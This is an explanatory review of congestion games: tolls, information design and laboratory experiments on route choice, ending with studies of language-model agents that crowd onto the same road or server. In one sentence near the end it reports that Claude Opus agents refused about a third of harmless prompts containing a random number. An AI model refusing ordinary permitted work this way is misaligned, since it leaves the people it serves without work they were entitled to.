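Real drivers often don't take the fastest route. In *On Network Congestion Reduction Using Public Signals Under Boundedly Rational User Equilibria*, Massicot and Langbort (2024) assume that drivers accept any route that takes at most ε longer than the fastest one. This makes many traffic patterns possible, and the planner in their model prepares for the worst of them.

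On parallel roads, this tolerance lengthens the average trip by at most ε, so a planner who designs messages for perfectly rational drivers risks little if ε is small. On other networks, the loss can be a multiple of ε. In a Braess network where each wide road takes half an hour, every trip takes an hour in equilibrium, but drivers who tolerate an extra 30 minutes might all take the link and need two hours. If many such networks are connected in a row, drivers who cross them all can lose ε on each, even if they always choose the fastest route themselves.

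Tolerance can also change which public policy is best. In one example, road 1 is equally likely to take 1.6 + x/5 hours, where x is its share of the traffic, or 2 hours. The paper's travel times imply that road 2 takes 1.5 + y/2 hours, where y is the remaining share of the traffic.

| Drivers' tolerance | Worst average trip under silence | Worst average trip under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.833 hours | 1.857 hours |
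| 6 minutes | 1.900 hours | 1.871 hours |

Silence is best if the tolerance is below about 1.7 minutes, partial disclosure is best between 1.7 and 5.3 minutes, and full disclosure is best between 5.3 and 6 minutes. Disclosure limits the damage from tolerance because neither road ever takes more than two hours. When drivers know that road 1 takes two hours, every trip takes two hours anyway, so their tolerance can't make the average worse. But if the planner discloses everything because it assumes a six-minute tolerance, and drivers are actually perfectly rational, their trips take about 1.4 minutes longer than they would under silence.

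If drivers will tolerate any delay, however long, disclosing nothing is again best. The worst traffic pattern can then differ from message to message, and the average of these worst cases is at least as bad as the worst average for a single pattern. The same argument, with "best" in place of "worst", shows why information can't hurt a lone decision-maker. Massicot and Langbort find no general trend between the extremes of tolerance, and in another of their examples full disclosure is best only for a middle range.

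Planning for the worst case also ignores mistakes that help. In Pigou's example, if a tenth of the drivers stay on the fixed road because they don't mind losing six minutes, the average trip falls from 60 minutes to 54.6.

### A toll equal to the externality

A toll can make drivers take into account the delay they cause others. If road j takes w_j(x_j) hours with traffic x_j, the total travel time is the sum of x_j·w_j(x_j). One more driver on road j therefore adds

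w_j(x_j) + x_j·w_j′(x_j).

The first term is the driver's own travel time and the second is the externality. At the planner's optimum, their sum is the same for every road in use. If each driver pays a toll equal to the second term, the sum becomes the driver's own cost, so selfish choices lead to the optimum. Players who prepared for twice as many rivals as there were behaved as if they paid this toll.

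On the quadratic roads, the toll in hours is 2x² on A and 2y² on B. With these tolls, drivers on a good day switch roads until 1/2 + 3x² = 1 + 3y², which gives x = 7/12, the planner's split.

| | Average trip without tolls | Average trip with tolls |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1.25 hours | 1.25 hours |
| Bulletin | 1.3125 hours | 1.2292 hours |

In general, after any public message, drivers who pay the toll choose the split with the lowest average travel time given what they have heard. Together they act like the lone decision-maker, whom information can't hurt, so the message can't lengthen their trips on average. The same argument applies to each further piece of public information, so full disclosure is the best public policy and the planner doesn't have to search for one. Private messages can't improve on it either, because full disclosure already leads to the optimum in every state.

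Ferguson, Brown and Marden prove in *Information Signalling with Concurrent Monetary Incentives in Bayesian Congestion Games* that with these tolls, no public signal can raise the expected travel time on any road network with very many drivers, each of whom has a negligible effect on traffic. They assume that travel times are positive, smooth and convex in traffic, and never fall as traffic rises. In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Unintended Consequences* (2022), they simulated two roads and gave drivers increasingly precise information about conditions. More precise information made trips longer without tolls and shorter with them.

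### What the toll-setter must know

The guarantee requires tolls that change with each message. On the quadratic roads, the right tolls when the planner stays silent are the same on both roads. Because they are equal, they don't affect anyone's choice of road, so if the planner keeps them and starts broadcasting the bulletin, the average trip still rises to 1.3125 hours.

A fixed toll can still help. In an example by Ferguson and colleagues, road 1 takes 1 + x hours, and road 2 takes either y or 2 + y hours, with equal probability.

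| | Average trip under silence | Average trip under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| No toll | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Fixed toll of half an hour on road 1 | 1.625 hours | 1.4375 hours |
| Toll that changes with the message | 1.5 hours | 1.375 hours |

Disclosure and a fixed toll together shorten the average trip, but neither does so alone. The toll does harm if the planner discloses nothing.

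To set the changing toll, the planner has to know how each road's travel time depends on traffic, how many people are driving, and what drivers believe after each message. If drivers also get news from other sources, a toll based only on the planner's message may be wrong. The model also adds tolls directly to travel times, which assumes that every driver puts the same value on an hour. Ferguson and colleagues leave to future work the cases where the planner's information is uncertain or where drivers differ in their beliefs or their response to tolls.

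The toll doesn't have to be exact, however. On the quadratic roads, only the difference between the two tolls matters, and the ideal difference is worth 20 minutes of a driver's time. If the better road's toll is worth τ hours more than the other's, a share 1/4 − τ/2 of all drivers moves to the better road when they hear the bulletin. The bulletin shortens the average trip as long as this share is between 0 and 1/6, which is true for any toll difference worth between 10 and 30 minutes.

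These travel times exclude tolls. If the planner charges a toll worth 20 minutes on the better road and keeps the money, the average driver's total cost is about 85 minutes, compared with 75 when the planner discloses nothing and charges no toll. Drivers gain only if the planner returns the money to them. The planner could charge a toll worth 8 minutes and 20 seconds on the better road and pay each driver on the other road the equivalent of 11 minutes and 40 seconds. The payments then balance, and drivers save 75 seconds on average, as much as they would with the best private advice.

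## Does more information hurt when people play these games?

In laboratory experiments with paid participants, whether more information hurts depends on what it is about. Information about road conditions has raised travel costs in games where theory predicts it would. Information about what other drivers did in earlier rounds usually has small effects, though in a recent experiment it made outcomes worse at first and better later.

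### Seeing how many people took each route

In *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026), groups of six people chose repeatedly between two routes. Each driver on route a lost 1 point for every driver on it, and each driver on route b lost 2 points for every driver on it. If four people take a and two take b, everyone loses 4 points. A driver who switched from a to b would lose 6 points, and one who switched from b to a would lose 5, so nobody has a reason to switch.

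This split also has the lowest total cost. With x people on route a, the average cost is 4 + (x − 4)²/2 points, so one person on the wrong route raises it from 4 to 4.5. Because the equilibrium is efficient, this game tests whether information helps people find a good equilibrium, and can't produce the harm that arises when informed drivers settle into a worse one. If the six people can't coordinate and all randomise as in the symmetric equilibrium, each takes route a with probability 11/15, and the average cost is 4.67 points.

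The experiment had 48 groups, 36 in China and 12 in the US. Each group played 40 rounds in each of three conditions, in varying order. In one condition, people saw only their own earnings after each round. They could infer little about traffic from their earnings, because each trip had a random value between 6 and 16 points that they never saw. In another condition, all six people in the group also saw how many drivers had taken each route, and in the third only three did. The computer chose one block of 40 rounds for payment, at 14 points to the dollar. An average block was worth about $19, and participants also received $10 for attending.

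The study's *Online Appendices* (2025) give the following average costs for the first two conditions that each group played.

| Who saw past traffic | First ten rounds | Last ten rounds | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
| Three of the six | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everyone | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Informing everyone raised the average cost by 2.6% in the first ten rounds and lowered it by 4.8% in the last ten. Both differences are statistically significant, but the 1.5% reduction over all 40 rounds is not. The paper reports that informing only half the group also helps in the long run, but in the data shown here the costs don't differ significantly from those of informing everyone or no one.

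On average, about four people took route a in every condition, so nearly all the loss came from fluctuations around that number. The standard deviation of the number on route a fell from 1.15 in the first ten rounds to 0.82 in the last ten when everyone was informed, but only from 1.09 to 1.05 when nobody was. Groups that began with full information also learned to keep the exact four–two split from one round to the next. The share of successive rounds in which they did so rose from 6% early on to 38% at the end, while for groups that began with no information it rose only from 10% to 11%.

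Experience may substitute for information. Groups that played the uninformed condition last, after both of the others, had an average cost of 4.38 points over its 40 rounds, compared with 4.46 for groups that played either of the informed conditions last. In a final block of 40 rounds, participants could choose whether to be informed, with a randomly drawn fee or bonus for being informed. Noussair and Qiao found no significant difference in cost between groups with zero, one or six informed members, although there were only 12 to 17 groups of each kind. Past traffic data may therefore help people learn the game faster but not help them much once they know it.

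### Departure times and live traffic

Drivers can also avoid one another by leaving at different times. *Road Traffic Congestion and Public Information* (Ziegelmeyer, Koessler and colleagues, 2007) tested a version of the rush-hour bottleneck model in which participants chose when to leave for a common destination. Some saw how many people had departed at each time in earlier rounds. This information made no detectable difference, and travel costs were close to the equilibrium prediction with or without it. Coordination was no worse in a second study with four times as many drivers.

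In the learning model that best described these participants, people repeat choices that have worked well for them, so figures about everyone else's departures have little influence on what they do. This may explain the result.

*Commuters route choice behaviour* (Selten, Chmura and colleagues, 2007) also compared two kinds of feedback about past trips. In each session, 18 people chose between a main road and a side road with less capacity. After each round, participants in one treatment learned only their own travel time, while those in the other learned the times on both roads. The average number of drivers on each road was close to the pure equilibrium, but traffic kept fluctuating until the end of the sessions.

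Live information about other drivers had little effect on route choices even in a much more complicated network. In *Route vs. Segment*, Mak, Gisches and Rapoport (2014) had ten groups of 18 students play for 50 rounds. The network had eight routes of three road stretches each, and many routes shared stretches. Half the groups chose a whole route at the start of each round. The others chose one stretch at a time and saw where all 18 drivers were before each further choice. Everyone saw the full traffic figures after each round.

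Both versions have the same equilibrium traffic, in which every trip costs 100 tokens. About 3.3 billion assignments of people to routes produce this traffic, and participants had no way to agree on one. Traffic still moved quickly towards the equilibrium in both versions, and Mak and colleagues found no significant difference in route choices between them. People without live information switched routes more often, but their switches cancelled out. Participants earned $20.90 on average, including $5 for attending. Since they began every round with 140 tokens, worth $1.40, these earnings imply that an average trip cost about 108 tokens, or 8% more than in equilibrium.

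### News about the road itself

Information about road conditions can change the equilibrium itself. Rapoport and colleagues tested this in a game with two roads whose capacities varied unpredictably. Players were paid according to performance, and each treatment lasted 80 rounds. Information about road conditions before the trip raised total cost when the two capacities rose and fell together and lowered it when they varied independently, as the theory of Lindsey and colleagues predicts.

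*An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* (Wijayaratna, Dixit and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar effect on Braess' network, in which a link connects two routes. Using a narrow road cost each driver 1 unit for every driver on it, and using a wide road always cost 10. The link usually cost 1 unit, but an incident raised that to 20 in a fifth of rounds.

Twelve drivers who don't know the link's condition should avoid it. If they split evenly between the two original routes, each driver's cost is 16 units, while the route over the link would cost 16.8 on average. Suppose a sign just before the link shows whether it is clear. In equilibrium, eight drivers pass the sign, and five of them take the link when it is clear. With the sign, each driver's cost averages 18 units, so the predicted total rises from 192 to 216.

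The experiment had 12 groups of 12 people, who played 20 rounds with the sign and 20 without it. Participants could earn about 25 Australian dollars on average, including a fixed fee of 5 dollars and earnings from randomly chosen rounds. After every round, everyone saw the traffic conditions that all the participants had faced, so the two treatments differed only in the news about the link.

| | Predicted total cost | Average over 20 rounds | Average over last 3 rounds |
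|---|---|---|---|
| No sign | 192 | 210.6 | 194.8 |
| Sign before the link | 216 | 219.2 | 219.3 |

The sign raised the total cost by 4% on average, and costs were higher with it in 11 of the 12 groups. The increase was smaller than the predicted 12.5% mainly because people without the sign didn't all avoid the link, as they would in equilibrium. On average, 1.8 of the 12 people in a group risked taking it. By the last three rounds, costs without the sign had fallen close to the prediction and the gap had grown to 12.6%, although three rounds per group are too few to measure it precisely.

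The sign also made total costs more predictable, reducing their standard deviation from 24.9 to 15.5. After incidents, groups with the sign usually had lower costs, because some people without it drove onto the blocked link. Drivers who worry about very long trips might therefore accept a slightly longer average trip to have the sign.

A pilot study, *The Role of Incomplete Information and Others' Choice in Reducing Traffic*, also found some support for the idea that incomplete information reduces traffic on Braess' network. But Wijayaratna and colleagues describe an experiment by Lu, Gao and Ben-Elia in which news of incidents shortened total travel time on a network with three routes. The benefit shrank when participants also learned how the routes they hadn't taken had performed. Wijayaratna and colleagues also describe an experiment by Knorr, Chmura and colleagues in which informing everyone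 about a tolled road and a free one did not significantly benefit any individual traveller.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because only some kinds of information change the equilibrium. A record of past traffic does not change the roads' travel costs, so any harm must come from people failing to coordinate. That harm should fade as they learn, and in Noussair and Qiao's experiment it turned into a benefit. News about a road's condition changes which routes are worth taking. If the new equilibrium is worse, the harm can grow over the rounds because experience brings people closer to that equilibrium, as happened with the sign.

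The shape of the cost function determines when this second kind of harm is possible. Rapoport and colleagues predict harm only when costs are convex, while Wijayaratna and colleagues found harm with linear costs because their roads formed Braess' network. An experiment with linear costs on two parallel roads could easily find no harm without contradicting the theory.

People also don't respond to information the way equilibrium models assume. In *Aggregate and individual effects of information in a coordination (traffic) game*, Ashraf, Brown and colleagues (2023) gave information to people who had already played a traffic game. The game is about coordinating with other drivers, so players are more uncertain about those drivers' choices than about the condition of the roads. The information changed neither group nor individual earnings.

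In their second study, each participant played against a fixed record of earlier participants' choices. Nobody else could react to the information, so each participant was like the lone driver, whom information can't hurt if she uses it well. Informed participants switched roads more often, and their switches paid better than those of uninformed participants. But switching still lowered earnings on average, so information didn't generally raise them. Only people who had the information from their first round seemed to gain. Ashraf and colleagues' result suggests that traffic information can be worth little because people may use it to change roads too often, as well as because of crowding.

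The data from Noussair and Qiao's experiment give only limited support to the explanation that information did harm early on because informed drivers all rushed to whichever route had just been cheaper. In the first ten rounds, the route that was cheaper in one round became the more expensive one in the next 22% of the time in groups that began with full information, and 20% of the time in groups that began with none. The study's working-paper version (2025) likewise reports that groups' tendency to overreact or underreact depended only mildly on how much information they had.

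### What simulated learners add

To see how learning might produce these patterns, Noussair and Qiao simulated groups with two kinds of learning model. In the first, players favour the route that has paid better, and one parameter sets how strongly. When it is below 0.25, simulated groups do best if nobody sees past traffic. Above 0.34, they do better with half the group informed than with nobody informed. The value that best fits the real participants is 0.32, close to the point where information switches from harmful to helpful. This may be one reason the measured effects were small.

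In the second kind of model, players recall a few randomly chosen past rounds and take the route that did better in them. This model fits the participants' behavior more closely, especially if players differ in how many rounds they recall. It fits best when they recall at most two or three rounds. Because players recall different rounds, their responses vary, which can keep them from all switching routes at once.

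In simulations of both models, informed players incur higher costs than uninformed ones when only half the group sees past traffic. The participants showed the opposite pattern. In the groups that began with this condition, informed players had an average cost of 4.49 points and uninformed players 4.63. The second model also does not easily explain why information lowers costs in the long run. If players recall the same number of rounds with or without information, seeing past traffic lowers costs in late rounds only when they recall at least 13 rounds, far more than the best-fitting estimate.

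### Navigation apps on real roads

The laboratory results don't measure how much time navigation apps save or waste in a city. Participants choose among a few routes and care only about the cost of the trip, whereas real drivers also consider reliability, tolls and the type of road, as Wijayaratna and colleagues acknowledge. Simulations of app users, such as Bittihn and Schadschneider's, can model traffic in more detail, but their results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how drivers respond.

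In a real-world experiment, *Empirical Study of Effect of Dynamic Travel Time Information* (2020), people chose repeatedly between two routes for each of five trips over several days. They received regularly updated figures for the average travel time on each route and how much it varied. Information about past travel times made choices 10% more rational on average, by the study's measure, and made drivers less likely to stick to their usual route. These results concern individual choices and don't show whether total travel time rose or fell.

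Good field evidence on that question is hard to find. Noussair and Qiao say there is weak scientific support for the idea that past traffic data reduce congestion, and Wijayaratna and colleagues asked for field tests of the harm they found in the laboratory.

Comparing app users with other drivers also wouldn't show whether the app helps drivers overall. Suppose 40% of the drivers on the two quadratic roads have an app that always names the better road. Their trips take 1.24 hours on average, three minutes less than other drivers' trips. But the average for all drivers is 1.27 hours, over a minute longer than if nobody had the app.

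## What happens when AI agents share the same information?

In theory, when information harms players, it usually does so by leading them to a worse equilibrium. Experiments have found another kind of harm among AI agents that run on the same language model, the type of program behind chatbots. These agents can respond to a message so similarly that they crowd onto one resource, even though any one of them would gain by leaving it.

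### Four messages about two equal roads

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents commute for 60 simulated days on two identical roads. A road carrying a share x of the traffic takes 20 + 80x minutes. An even split is both the only pure equilibrium and the planner's optimum, and every trip then takes 60 minutes. If each agent chose by coin toss, trips would average 60.8 minutes. News about other drivers can't make this equilibrium worse, so any large loss must come from agents failing to reach it.

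Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which answered without first reasoning step by step. Every day it received the rules, the road it took and its travel time on each of the last five days, one of four messages, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. There were ten runs for each message.

| Message | Share taking the road that was emptier the day before | Share changing roads each day | Average trip in minutes |
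|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times | 69% | 66% | 71 |
| A tip naming the emptier road | 54% | 71% | 64 |
| The tip and a warning that others may follow it | 4% | 7% | 95 |

If a share f of the agents takes the road that was emptier the day before, the average trip that day takes 60 + 160(f − 1/2)² minutes. The average is therefore 100 minutes whether everyone takes that road or everyone avoids it. When the agents received no message, they rushed to it. In one run, 29 of the 50 agents took the slower road one day. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the other 21 stayed, which put 48 agents on one road.

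The same information can have opposite effects on different populations. Telling the GPT agents yesterday's travel times shortened their trips by 25 minutes. The study also simulated simple learners, who usually take the road that has been faster for them. They averaged 61 minutes without a message, but when told yesterday's times, they all favoured the same road and averaged 91 minutes. In a few runs with two other language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, sharing yesterday's times also lengthened the average trip, from 73 to 83 minutes.

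### A warning that prevents what it predicts

The warning said that many drivers would probably switch to the emptier road and might congest it. Nearly all the agents therefore stayed on the crowded road, so the predicted switch never happened. In a typical split, 47 agents took the crowded road and 3 took the other. The 47 needed 95.2 minutes each, and any one of them could have cut that to 26.4 by switching alone, so the split was not an equilibrium. The agents were responding to the message's prediction about the others rather than to what the others did.

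The agents didn't correct the mistake with experience. In groups of 20, warned agents changed roads only 3% of the time after a slow day, and the few who tried the empty road always went back the next day. All ten of the larger groups were still stuck after 100 days. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion, though these explanations may not reflect how the model decides.

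Adding yesterday's times to the warning only reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes. When agents had only the tip, adding yesterday's times raised the average from 64 to 80 minutes because too many agents followed the tip. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the warning with yesterday's times on day 31, almost everyone took the empty road, and trips took 94 to 100 minutes that day. Within a week, the average had fallen to about 70 minutes.

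### Why it helped to warn a quarter of the agents

Groups did better when some agents received the warning and the rest received yesterday's times.

| Agents warned, out of 50 | Average trip in minutes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 6 | 67 |
| 12 | 64 |
| 25 | 67 |
| 38 | 78 |
| 50 | 95 |

Agents who see yesterday's times choose the emptier road too often, about 70% of the time, while warned agents choose it only about 4% of the time. If neither group changes its habits, warning about 30% of agents would put half of all agents on that road on average (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4% ≈ 50%). In the experiment, the best result came from warning 12 of 50 agents, or 5 of 20 in smaller groups.

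The improvement here comes from two opposite mistakes cancelling out. On the quadratic roads, informing a sixth of the drivers also worked better than informing everyone, but the drivers there made no mistakes.

### Other models and more reasoning

The harm from the warning depended on the model and on whether the model reasoned before answering. The next table gives averages over five runs.

| Model | Tip only | Tip and warning |
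|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning helped warned copies of GPT-5.4-mini but hurt copies of GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. With reasoning, Luna's agents avoided the emptier road even when they got the tip without the warning, apparently because they worked out on their own that others might follow the tip. Claude and Gemini agents also tended to avoid that road, so the warning had less room to change their choices.

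The warning's wording also mattered. GPT-5.4-mini agents got as badly stuck with one rephrased version as with the original, but with another they averaged 83 minutes. These results show that a shared message can cause severe crowding, but not how severe the crowding would be in general.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people, who played in twelve groups of 20 for 40 rounds and earned a larger bonus for shorter trips. Six groups saw yesterday's times and averaged 62.0 minutes. The other six saw the tip and warning and averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4-mini agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

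The people did about as well as if they had chosen roads by tossing coins, which would also give 62 minutes. They seem to have managed this by responding to the warning in different ways. Of the 119 who described their usual response, 38 said they took the road that looked faster and 47 said they took the other because they expected people to switch. Individuals also kept to their habits, whereas the agents all behaved much alike. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents, unlike the people, were asked to think about how other drivers would react.

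Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT-5.4-mini agents in 24 groups, all of which received the warning.

| Group | Share of people taking the emptier road | Average trip for agents | Average trip for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 65% | 61 minutes | 61 minutes |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 83% | 67 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 91% | 80 minutes | 44 minutes |

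The agents kept avoiding the emptier road, and the people increasingly took it. With 15 agents on one road and five people on the other, the trips take 80 and 40 minutes. The people are all on the faster road already, so they can't shorten the agents' trip any further, but an agent who switched would save 36 minutes. The people benefited from the agents' behavior without needing to understand it. They knew that some players were AI, but in the groups with five agents their average guess was 63%, when the true share was 25%.

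The average trip took 71 minutes in the groups with 15 agents, much less than the 96 minutes in groups of only agents. But trip times differed greatly between the two kinds of player, and people who sent agents to act for them would bear most of the delay.

### Proof that a server works again

Unlike the roads in that experiment, the resources in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) change, and the agents receive reports about them. Sixteen agents each had one job to run on server A or server B within four rounds. B could process two jobs per round. A was down for two rounds and then had room for six jobs, but the status report was always two rounds old, so it still listed A as unavailable after A came back up.

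Showing agents how many requests each server had received could help or hurt. When A worked from the start and GPT-6 Luna agents could see these counts, all 16 chose A. The ten that A turned away all chose B, and the eight still waiting all returned to A. Jobs waited 1.25 rounds on average, compared with 0.83 when the agents couldn't see the counts. After a breakdown, however, the counts could show agents that A was working again. In one version, Claude Haiku 5.5 agents missed 20% of deadlines when they could see the counts, compared with 74% when they couldn't.

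The report's layout also had a large effect. When Haiku agents knew that A might recover but had no proof, 1% tried it after reading a compact report, compared with 99% after reading a longer report with the same capacities and a separate timestamp for each server. An earlier study, *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), also found that presentation affects whether agents synchronize their actions.

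Ezaki and colleagues tested how agents respond to proof that A is working. They fixed the earlier rounds so that nine agents had one round left, with room for six jobs on A and two on B, then showed all nine a record that A had just completed a job. In 24 groups of Haiku agents that knew a recovery would last, every agent chose A, so each group finished six jobs when it could have finished eight. Seeing the record still reduced missed deadlines from 30% to 19%.

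Sending all nine jobs to A is not an equilibrium. If eight agents choose A, the ninth succeeds with probability 6/9 by joining them and with certainty by choosing B. The following benchmarks separate the loss of two jobs into three parts.

| How the nine agents choose | Expected number of jobs completed |
|---|---|
| A planner assigns them | 8 |
| Each chooses A with the best common probability, 0.74 | 7.40 |
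| Symmetric equilibrium, where each chooses A with probability 0.81 | 7.29 |
| All choose A | 6 |

The agents lose 0.6 jobs because they can't coordinate, and another 0.11 because of the externality, which leads agents in equilibrium to choose A slightly too often. They lose the other 1.29 because they all reason to the same answer. The equilibrium assumes agents know that nine jobs remain, but telling the Haiku agents this didn't change their choices.

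The same thing happened with stronger models that reasoned before answering. In a comparison of five models, nearly all agents running on Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A after seeing the record, and they completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents favoured the smaller server and completed 4.9.

Crowding onto A did no harm when only six jobs remained or when the agents had another round. But when A had room for only three jobs, the record raised the share of Luna agents choosing A from 36% to 91% and lowered the average number of completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75, out of a possible five.

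### Giving each agent a different number

A random number can make identical agents act differently. Ezaki and colleagues added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without saying what to do with it. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts, so only the grouping differed.

| Model | Jobs completed with no number | With one number for the group | With a different number for each agent |
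|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol agents sent about 73% of their requests to A whether the numbers were shared or distinct, but sharing changed which agents moved together. In a related test, no Sol agent with a number below 0.7 chose B, but two thirds of those with higher numbers did. When all nine agents saw the same high number, most of them could therefore go to B, which had room for only two.

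Haiku agents ignored the numbers until they received a rule for using them. When the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to choose B and all others to choose A, Haiku and Sol agents followed the rule and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A planner could give drivers on the quadratic roads the same kind of private advice. Numbers alone are less dependable, because Opus agents refused to answer a third of the prompts that contained a number.

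### Scarce capacity and simple agents

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, finds that whether agents crowd together less when they differ from one another and learn from experience depends on how scarce the resource is. In a game with the same form as the El Farol problem, seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with capacity C. If at most C of them try, those who tried gain a point and the others lose one. If more than C try, the resource is overloaded, and those who tried lose a point while the others gain one.

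When capacity was below about half the number of agents, learning and a mix of models caused more overloads than the simplest agents did. Above that level, overloads among the more sophisticated agents fell almost to zero. When capacity was scarce, learning did the most harm if all the agents ran on the same model. Letting diverse agents group with others of similar habits reduced overloads under scarcity but increased them slightly when capacity was plentiful.

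But the comparison favours the simplest agents, because Johnson built them to try at random with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents. The others never learned C. They ran on very small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which predicted the next number in a list of past attendances. Separate code then used C to turn each prediction into a probability of trying.

Much of the pattern would appear without any language models. Here are the chances of an overload when seven agents choose independently:

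| Capacity | Each tries with probability C/7 | Each tries with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, which is half the number of agents and close to where Johnson's results cross. At a capacity of one, his most sophisticated agents overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, about as often as coin tossers would. He recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging points install identical, cheap software in all the cars. That advice works only if someone sets the software to try for a charger at the right rate, which requires knowing the number of cars and chargers.

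### Larger models at the bar

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave larger models a similar game and told them the number of players and the capacity. With four agents and room for two, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overfilled the bar in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models from the same companies. Agents that each went independently with probability C/N (1/2 here) would overfill it in 31.25% of rounds.

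That last figure is a poor prediction of what self-interested players would do. An agent that stays home wins a point only when the other three overfill the bar. If each of those three goes with probability 1/2, going wins half the time and staying home wins one time in eight. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.65 and the bar overfills 57% of the time. The smaller models' result is close to this, so the scoring rule may explain most of their excess over random choice. Only the larger models did clearly worse than equilibrium.

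It's also unclear whether their size was the cause. The 43 runs varied the models, the capacity, the agents' assigned personalities and the amount of added randomness at the same time, which Mori and Johnson acknowledge may have distorted the comparison. Personality had a large effect. With three agents and one place, the bar overfilled in 25% of rounds when all the agents were prompted to be cautious and in 89% when they were prompted to be optimistic, compared with 50% in the symmetric equilibrium.

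Mori and Johnson suggest that large models overload the bar because they reason alike. If each agent goes with probability p and any two agents' choices have correlation ρ, the variance of attendance is Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so positive correlation makes very full and very empty evenings more common. But in the groups with matching personalities, the agents' choices were only weakly correlated from round to round. These groups probably overfilled the bar mainly because each agent went too often. Three independent agents who each go 80% of the time would overfill a one-place bar on 90% of evenings.

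### Agents that need to differ

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that similar agents reason alike, from a test without congestion. People and 16 language models had to name things such as a city or a letter. When players were rewarded for answering differently from each other, two copies of the same model still matched 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies did. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy changed its stated reasoning but had little effect on how often the answers matched.

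Harm that occurs because agents reason alike needs a different remedy from harm that occurs in equilibrium. A toll can correct a bad equilibrium, but it may have little effect on agents who already pass up a saving of 69 minutes. Sending such agents different messages or having them choose at random can spread them out.

Bringing agents closer to equilibrium doesn't always improve outcomes. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), language-model agents repeatedly chose routes on Braess' network. They changed routes less and played closer to equilibrium when their prompts included less information about what the others had done. Equilibrium play would save the agents time on two equal roads, but it can slow them down on Braess' network when the link is open.
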